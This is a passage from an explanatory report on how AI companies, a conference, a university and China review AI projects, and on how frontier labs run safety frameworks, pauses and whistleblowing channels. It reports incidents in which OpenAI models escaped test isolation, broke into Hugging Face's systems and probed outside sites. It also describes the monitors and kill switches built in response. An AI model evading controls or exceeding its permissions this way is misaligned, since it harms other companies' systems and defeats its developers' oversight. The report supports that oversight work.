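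Google's researchers needed internal approval to publish. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, later wrote that the team had submitted the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google had often approved papers at equally short notice. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. In early December, Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. The paper came out in March 2021.

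The review process was unfair because managers at a company investing heavily in language models decided whether its staff could criticise those models, and the author couldn't answer her critics directly. Dean's criticism of the paper could still have been entirely correct, since reviewers often ask for missing references. Journals use anonymous reviewers too, but a journal editor doesn't employ the author and can't stop her from publishing elsewhere. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra check on "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three papers.

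#### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition in AI to explain the revision. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

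There is a reasonable case for some military work, such as defending hospitals from cyberattacks, but the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with armed forces on cybersecurity. Removing the weapons ban makes a reviewer's job harder because she can no longer reject a weapon by citing the ban. She has to persuade executives that the harm outweighs the benefit, in a company that has publicly committed to supporting national security.

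### Microsoft: review of sensitive uses

Microsoft reviews an AI project more closely when foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as software that sets priorities for access to health care and cameras in public places that might deter people from assembling. The company's Office of Responsible AI examines these cases and advises the engineers or the staff who build systems for particular customers.

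The office has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and almost 30% involved systems built for individual customers. Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in that year. In these reviews, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. This saves experts' time, but a team that makes its product sound less risky than it is could get the wrong requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

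These figures measure how much work the reviewers do, but not how often they refuse or substantially change a project. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* also reports that the company says it has declined to build or deploy certain applications. Microsoft's published case studies mostly describe products that it released with extra safeguards. For example, users of Browse with Copilot, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, can watch what it does and interrupt it. Since Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

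### China: committees required by law

In China, organisations that do sensitive research must have an ethics committee. Concern about research ethics grew after 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Investigators found that he had forged an ethical approval. General rules on ethics review took effect in December 2023. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the work that needs review, including AI models that can sway public opinion and software that makes decisions largely by itself where people's lives may be at risk.

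Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant technology, ethics and law, and someone from outside the organisation. The members can approve a project, require changes to it or refuse it, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. For the riskiest kinds of research, a government body arranges a second review by outside experts, and the project can't go ahead without their agreement.

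Ten Chinese government agencies published separate trial measures for AI in April 2026. The 2025 draft required companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics committee or outsource the review, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version also provides for service centres that can carry out reviews. Reviewers should consider a project's scientific and social value, its effect on human well-being and whether its risks are reasonable, according to the GMT8 Press translation. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that high-risk activities need expert review. Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, psychological state or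 health.

The institutions are still developing. In May the industry ministry launched a pilot scheme to set up professional review bodies, write more than five standards and build a database of risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*.

Because review is a legal duty, a careless company can't opt out, which is an advantage over the American systems. But an in-house committee reviews its own employer's work, and a service centre may depend on fees from the developers it assesses. The standards are also partly political. According to CSET, the draft requires committees to confirm that technology doesn't undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could therefore object to a model because it helps people criticise the government, which many developers elsewhere would consider a benefit. Chinese authorities don't seem to have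 published how many AI projects the committees have refused, so it is too early to judge the effect.

### How the systems compare

| System | Independence | Timing | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Academics from several fields at the same university | Before the institute releases a grant | Can recommend refusal, but the institute decides |
| NeurIPS | Volunteers from outside the project, anonymous to the authors | After the authors finish the paper | Can advise rejection, but the programme committee decides |
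| Google | Employees and executives | Before launch or publication | Executives can stop a project |
| Microsoft | Employees | During development and before release | The company can decline a project |
| China | An in-house committee or a service centre, plus outside experts for high-risk work | Before the project begins | Committees and outside experts can refuse approval |

The NeurIPS reviewers are the most independent in the table, but they get involved last. Company reviewers can join a project early and see confidential details, but their careers depend on the executives whose plans they assess. Stanford's system is a sensible compromise for academic research, because its panel has no stake in a product and gives its advice before the researchers have spent the grant money. Stanford makes grants conditional on review, and a frontier AI company could do the same with computing power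 for large experiments. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies make permission to hire staff conditional on review.

China's example shows that a government can give ethics reviewers the power to reject projects, but it may then also decide what counts as ethical. A democracy with such a system would have a milder form of the same problem, since each new administration could change the standards.

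### Does review become paperwork?

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some people. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British experiment that supports this. A funding body required nanoscience researchers to submit a register of risks with their grant applications. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, very few discussed effects on the environment, and none discussed future effects on society.

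Stanford's applicants did better, probably because the ESR asked specifically about society and someone replied to what they wrote. Expecting a reply also mattered. One engineer told the interviewers that their team didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel, so it spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology. Refusal statistics don't show this sort of effect. A low refusal rate can mean either that authors improve or drop their worst ideas before submitting them or that reviewers are too lenient.

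The complaint therefore holds for forms that nobody answers, but not for review in general. A form alone would probably not have produced the chemists' change of course, the removal of datasets at NeurIPS or Google's decision to turn down the loan project. But these are individual cases, and most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own systems. Bernstein's team didn't measure what researchers thought beforehand or compare them with a group that had no review. Some participants had chosen the grant programme because of its ethics review, so they may have been unusually willing to change their plans.

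Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research after it is done, as well as approving it in advance. Reviewers could then check whether the authors kept their promises and whether the harms they worried about were the ones that occurred. Stanford's panel planned to ask for yearly updates for a similar reason. Company reviewers could compare their original assessment of a product with what users had done with it six months after launch. If the company published the results, including the projects it had refused, outsiders could judge whether its reviewers had made a difference.

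## Safety review inside frontier AI companies

Ethics reviewers at Google and Microsoft mainly consider what customers might do with a product. A frontier AI company also has to consider what a model might do before it becomes a product, while researchers are training it or employees have just started using it. Safety frameworks govern decisions about the model at these stages. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff gather evidence and give advice, but the chief executive decides, alone or with one colleague. OpenAI's procedures failed badly in July 2026, when its models got into another company's systems, and OpenAI has since changed those procedures considerably.

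### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. The company promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's November account sets out different tests and safeguards for each stage of development, as 日本時事新聞 reports:

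1. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
2. Before employees use the model for ordinary work, evaluators test its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for one kind of failure, such as getting round security limits. Others replay past jobs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.
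3. During internal deployment, OpenAI uses the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it does for the public. Its monitors look especially for a model sending confidential data out of the company.
4. Before public release, evaluators run more tests and go back over the alerts from internal deployment. OpenAI publishes the results for its frontier models in a document called a system card.
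5. After release, people and AI agents search for misuse across many accounts. OpenAI offers some cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to specialists it has vetted.

The Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may examine the decision at any stage. It doesn't necessarily examine every move, and its advice doesn't bind the chief executive. On-call staff can halt a running job but not a launch.

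Safety staff can still influence a launch. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest public case of a safety concern delaying an OpenAI release. But the company had already paused training, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, so a launch would have been unusually awkward anyway.

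### What a safety case would add

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run won't cause serious harm outside the sandbox". Whoever writes it breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states any assumptions. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step. With an ordinary test report, the reader has to work out what the results imply about safety.

Companies usually argue that a powerful model is safe because it can't do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is aligned well enough not to try. The first argument gets harder to defend as models improve. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone during research, so a safety case for its strongest unreleased models would depend heavily on sandboxes and monitoring.

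In September 2026 OpenAI issued early guidelines for safety cases, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Safety cases should include the investigations because a company's claim that it can contain a model isn't very convincing if it hasn't explained the last time one escaped. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules, so employees shouldn't assume that every current training run has a full safety case behind it.

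A safety case also doesn't make the review independent. If the people who want a training run both write the argument and judge it, they can easily accept a weak assumption that an outsider would question.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer base their decisions on the company's regular Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its safety work.

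The policy also sets rules for external review of the reports, including how Anthropic chooses the reviewers and what access they get. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for the executives to pick sympathetic ones. The reviewers can expose a bad argument, but the two executives still make the decision.

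In 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder has the knowledge and authority to delay a model, but presumably also has a large financial interest in the company's success. Engineers should therefore think of this officer as an executive with a safety duty rather than an independent inspector.

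Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets the goals in the Roadmap, though some are easy to meet. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them: launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Starting a project is useful, but it doesn't show how much safer the models have become.

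### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise to pause was based on a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards it required. By May 2025 the policy also required Anthropic to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic cited competition from less careful developers and the growing difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new version would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

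Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, which weakens the otherwise reasonable argument from competition. A promise to pause is worth little unless it holds when pausing hurts the company. The difficulty of measuring thresholds could even justify more caution, because a company that can't rule out a danger could pause until it can. Anthropic might answer that such a rule would stop it almost permanently while rivals with weaker protections carried on. That objection is serious, and it suggests that the company couldn't realistically have kept its original promise.

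Many people had believed the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited them to hold the company to it. The critic made an exception for Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and whose comments had seemed consistent. Another participant disputed this exception, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

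The new version of Anthropic's safety policy leaves much more to the executives' judgement, and thezvi says flexibility is its basic design principle. Anthropic can still slow down, as it did when it delayed some training in the autumn, but outsiders can no longer use the policy to predict when it will. Employees who vouch for a policy should therefore check whether the company can change it, and tell people if it can.

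### Google DeepMind, and who has the final say

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes more formal use of safety cases. Under the September 2025 version, the company tests models for signs that they are approaching "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the framework doesn't give the final decision to a named executive, so it is harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible.

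| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a review happens | Before a model moves to the next stage | Every three to six months | When a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Main document | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report | Safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
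| Who can overrule | The board | The policy requires approval from the board and the trust only when the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | Not specified in the framework |

An evaluator cannot veto a release under any of these systems, so her influence depends on whether the people in the third row see her evidence and take it seriously.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities, with some safeguards reduced to measure those abilities fully. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

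OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, a day after one of its internal services failed. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote independent reports. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which exposed a weakness in the framework. Below the Critical level, the framework promised safeguards for deployment, so a model could be dangerous during a test without getting the review that a public launch would have triggered.

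It was also unclear whether the model had reached Critical. OpenAI was treating its newest public model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold worked (Fortune, 2026). Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of security flaw. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had classified as Critical, so it evidently hadn't given the earlier model that rating. When experts disagree about whether a real break-in crosses a threshold, the company has a lot of room to interpret its own rule.

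#### The earlier warnings

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) bases this account on a letter from members of Congress, which cites The New York Times. The letter also concerned three researchers whom OpenAI had since dismissed.

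This account of the conversation is third-hand, and the executives may have given other reasons. But the monitoring gaps OpenAI disclosed in August support the substance of the warning. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to the letter, OpenAI didn't mention the employees' warnings in its reply to an earlier enquiry from Congress on 31 August.

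Better monitoring would have given people a chance to prevent the breach, though someone would still have had to notice an alert and act on it in time. The reported answer also treated monitoring as a delay to the launch schedule, even though the model that did most of the damage wasn't going to be launched.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

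The company also put several barriers between its research and the internet. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher forgot to include a way to stop the experiment. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

On 29 October, OpenAI reported that in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what kind of behaviour it needs to catch, whereas a future model may do something they haven't thought of.

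At OpenAI, the engineer in the invented case would now have a much stronger position, because she could tell her manager that the company's own rules require the missing monitoring rather than argue from a professional code.

### The two pauses

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters in experiments where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time as engineers secured them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though the statement of 18 August gives no exact dates. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Before starting its largest planned run, it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved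 resources towards safety at the same time.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI used the pause to find the cause and add two independent layers of protection.

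Detection had clearly improved since July, but the response was weaker. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allowed. Control Room can shorten the last step, but someone still has to decide to use it. In the most obvious case, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically.

News reports at the time differed somewhat from this account. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI may have stopped some work on the 20th and announced a wider pause later. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have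 to pause again in future.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and chose the people who judged whether it had met them. Outsiders had trouble following even whether the pause was still in effect. On 29 October, the twenty House Democrats asked the company to maintain its pause until independent oversight existed, but according to OpenAI the pause had ended four weeks earlier.

### Access for outside evaluators

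Third-party evaluators can make a company's assessment more credible because they don't work for the executives whose decisions they examine. They can also tell the public things a company hasn't explained. In November 2026, for example, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to automating model development.

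An evaluator who sees only a finished model can test its abilities but can't check how the company trained or monitored it. In September, after details of the Hugging Face breach came out, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme too.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The published rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when evaluators may publish their findings.

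That access is much narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

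OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use.

Some limits are reasonable, since an evaluator with full access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. But a new engineer at OpenAI doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. By mid-November 2026 Altman hadn't kept the promise in the form he made it. The restriction on conversations matters most, because the two employees who warned about monitoring knew something that a test of the finished model wouldn't have revealed. Under Apollo's rules, an employee couldn't raise a problem like that with the evaluators in confidence without prior approval.

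### What the law requires in California and the EU

Parts of these frameworks are now compulsory. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They observe that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so they ask what each one commits a company to do. Vague wording is a problem if a regulator has to decide whether a company broke its framework.

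California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

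| Duty | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | Under the code, write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Before a release | Publish a report on the model, including a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Under the code, send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| Use inside the company | Regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Under the code, assess risks throughout the model's life |
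| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they were involved | Under the code, use independent evaluators in most cases |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the state, normally within 15 days | Report them to the AI Office |
| Stopping | No general duty to pause | Under the code, go ahead only if the company has judged the risks acceptable |

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May with these laws in mind. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

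Both systems leave the company to decide most of what its framework contains. In California, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The EU code is formally stricter, because a company that signs it promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. The company sets the criteria for that judgement, though it has to explain them to the regulator.

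The penalties also differ. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for one that spends far more on a single training run. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale.

It is still uncertain whether incident-reporting laws cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that California's law requires companies to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act excludes some research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that neither law covers an escape during an internal evaluation, even when the model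 has entered somebody else's systems.

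## Channels for raising concerns inside a company

An employee who notices something that a safety review missed can usually report it inside the company, openly or through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies on handling such reports, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only parts of theirs. The published policies give employees several ways to report concerns and forbid retaliation. But executives still decide what to do about a danger, and none of these companies regularly publishes the outcomes of the reports it receives.

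### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns and outside workers. It is dated 12 January, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have revised it since. It replaced a three-page version from October 2024, which was the first whistleblowing policy any frontier AI company had made public, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to speak up.

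OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of a safety policy | A risk of harm from OpenAI's technology, such as weak monitoring or a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework |
| Where to report it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous line | Preferably in ordinary work discussions, but at any time to Compliance or the anonymous line |
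| First reply | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| What OpenAI examines | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Possible result | Discipline, or better policies | No further action, or referral to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |

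In a misconduct case, OpenAI first checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and other staff and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may inform the board's Audit Committee.

OpenAI explicitly doesn't treat the review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. This is reasonable because people can disagree about a risk without anyone having done wrong, and an investigator looking for a culprit might not help. But if the right executives already know about a danger and have accepted it, Compliance can close the review even if the employee was right. A review limited to whether decision makers were informed might not have helped the two employees who had reportedly already warned OpenAI's executives about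 poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

Breaking a safety policy can belong in either track, as a safety concern if it was accidental or as misconduct if it was deliberate. An employee often can't tell which it was, but OpenAI invites reports from people who are unsure, so she can ask Compliance to consider both.

### Anonymity, good faith and retaliation

In April 2024, OpenAI introduced an anonymous Integrity Line that takes spoken and written reports at any hour. Compliance staff can send the reporter questions through the line without learning who she is, and OpenAI promises that it can't access metadata that would identify her. The content of her report can still identify her if only a few people knew about the problem.

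OpenAI protects anyone who reports in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected, as long as she didn't knowingly report something false or misleading.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and subtler punishments, such as repeatedly isolating someone. It doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who resents a report could retaliate and call it a performance review. AIWI also warns that employees usually can't enforce a company policy in court, because standard American tech contracts leave managers free to dismiss people.

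### Reporting outside the company

OpenAI's employees may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. OpenAI counts regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures as authorities, but not journalists or outside safety researchers. It also mentions the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety problems.

OpenAI's examples of misconduct include giving confidential information to third parties without authorisation, leaking to the media, using unapproved communication channels and, unless the law protects it, taking documents out of the company's systems. OpenAI also expects employees to report colleagues who do these things. The ban on leaks predates 2026, since OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already gave leaks as an example of something to report.

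Suppose an engineer uses a private messaging app to tell an outside evaluator that a test ran without monitoring. She has raised a safety concern, but she may also have broken two rules. The risk is real. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by AIWI founder Karl Koch and two co-authors (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

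OpenAI defends the ban by distinguishing between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, and by citing the importance of its technology to national security. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a weakness in a model's security could help a thief. But employees often can't explain a safety problem to an outsider without revealing something confidential. The policy would be easier to follow if OpenAI named independent safety organisations that employees could approach in confidence.

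AIWI had made 13 recommendations for improving the 2024 policy. In January 2026, AIWI judged that the new version at least partly followed eight of them. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no clear separation between Compliance and the executives, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI's pressure may not have caused the improvements, because OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations.

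### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published its procedure for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it "partial" because Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it hadn't published. The procedure is mainly for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

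Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and people can send them anonymously through a platform from an outside company, NAVEX. If a report concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead. That exception is useful but may be too narrow, because the officer also helps approve the Risk Reports. An employee who thinks a Risk Report is weak may have to complain to one of the people who approved it, unless she presents her objection as a complaint about the officer's own behaviour.

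The scaling policy itself also limits the channel's scope. Since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an employee who thinks the company should stop training a model has had less to cite as a violation. OpenAI's safety track is broader in this respect because it accepts concerns about harm even when nobody has broken a rule.

Anthropic promised continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews to check whether people follow its procedure. AIWI considers this the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company. The promise is valuable, but AIWI didn't know what Anthropic would measure or who would do the reviews. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised version with more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the scaling policy. Asking informally is a sensible first step for someone who has noticed a gap but doesn't yet want to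 accuse anyone.

### What the other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies' policies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It also scores each policy's quality out of 10.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The procedure for violations of its scaling policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation | 5.6 |
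| OpenAI | The full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy, but not the whistleblower policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Short promises of protection | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that directs reports to a compliance officer | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 |

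Google told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it has several internal whistleblowing policies besides its public code, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). xAI said it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

In mid-2026, Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. It planned to let employees report violations of its safety framework anonymously, and to send every report to the chief AI officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance group. People in these jobs would understand a technical report, but they, like Anthropic's officer, might have helped make the decision that the employee was reporting.

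### How outsiders grade these systems

AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, rates how open a company is about its reporting system. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy and explains the procedure. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and whether the people who reported were satisfied.

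AIWI rates six companies, all at Level 0 or above and none at Level 2. Only OpenAI has a "Yes" for Level 1. The table still shows "No" for Anthropic, although AIWI welcomed Anthropic's publication in December 2025. This may be an oversight, or AIWI may not count a partial policy.

The campaign asks for very little, because whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Even so, an AI company that AIWI hasn't named sent it a cease-and-desist letter over something it did.

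The Future of Life Institute also grades the content of the policies. It scores 29 features in five groups: reporting channels, protection, investigation, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. A feature gets zero if the institute finds no information about it. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group scores.

The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI promises this in its policy. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6. Google's 5.6 also relies on answers to the institute's survey about policies that outsiders can't read. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no separate procedure for such complaints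 in OpenAI's policy.

Another assessment shows that scores depend heavily on the evidence graders choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because xAI promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, which looked for many more details, gave xAI's policy 1 out of 10. An employee at xAI should probably put more weight on the lower score, because she can't learn from two sentences in a framework who will read her report.

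The institute's scores are more useful for finding weaknesses the companies share. No company scored a point for measuring whether its reporting system works, having outsiders audit it, or checking for retaliation for at least a year after a case. Meta's staff training earned the only points for governance. A well-written policy also doesn't prove that people can use it safely. The institute's reviewers warned that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined its reasonable policy scores.

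### What insiders say

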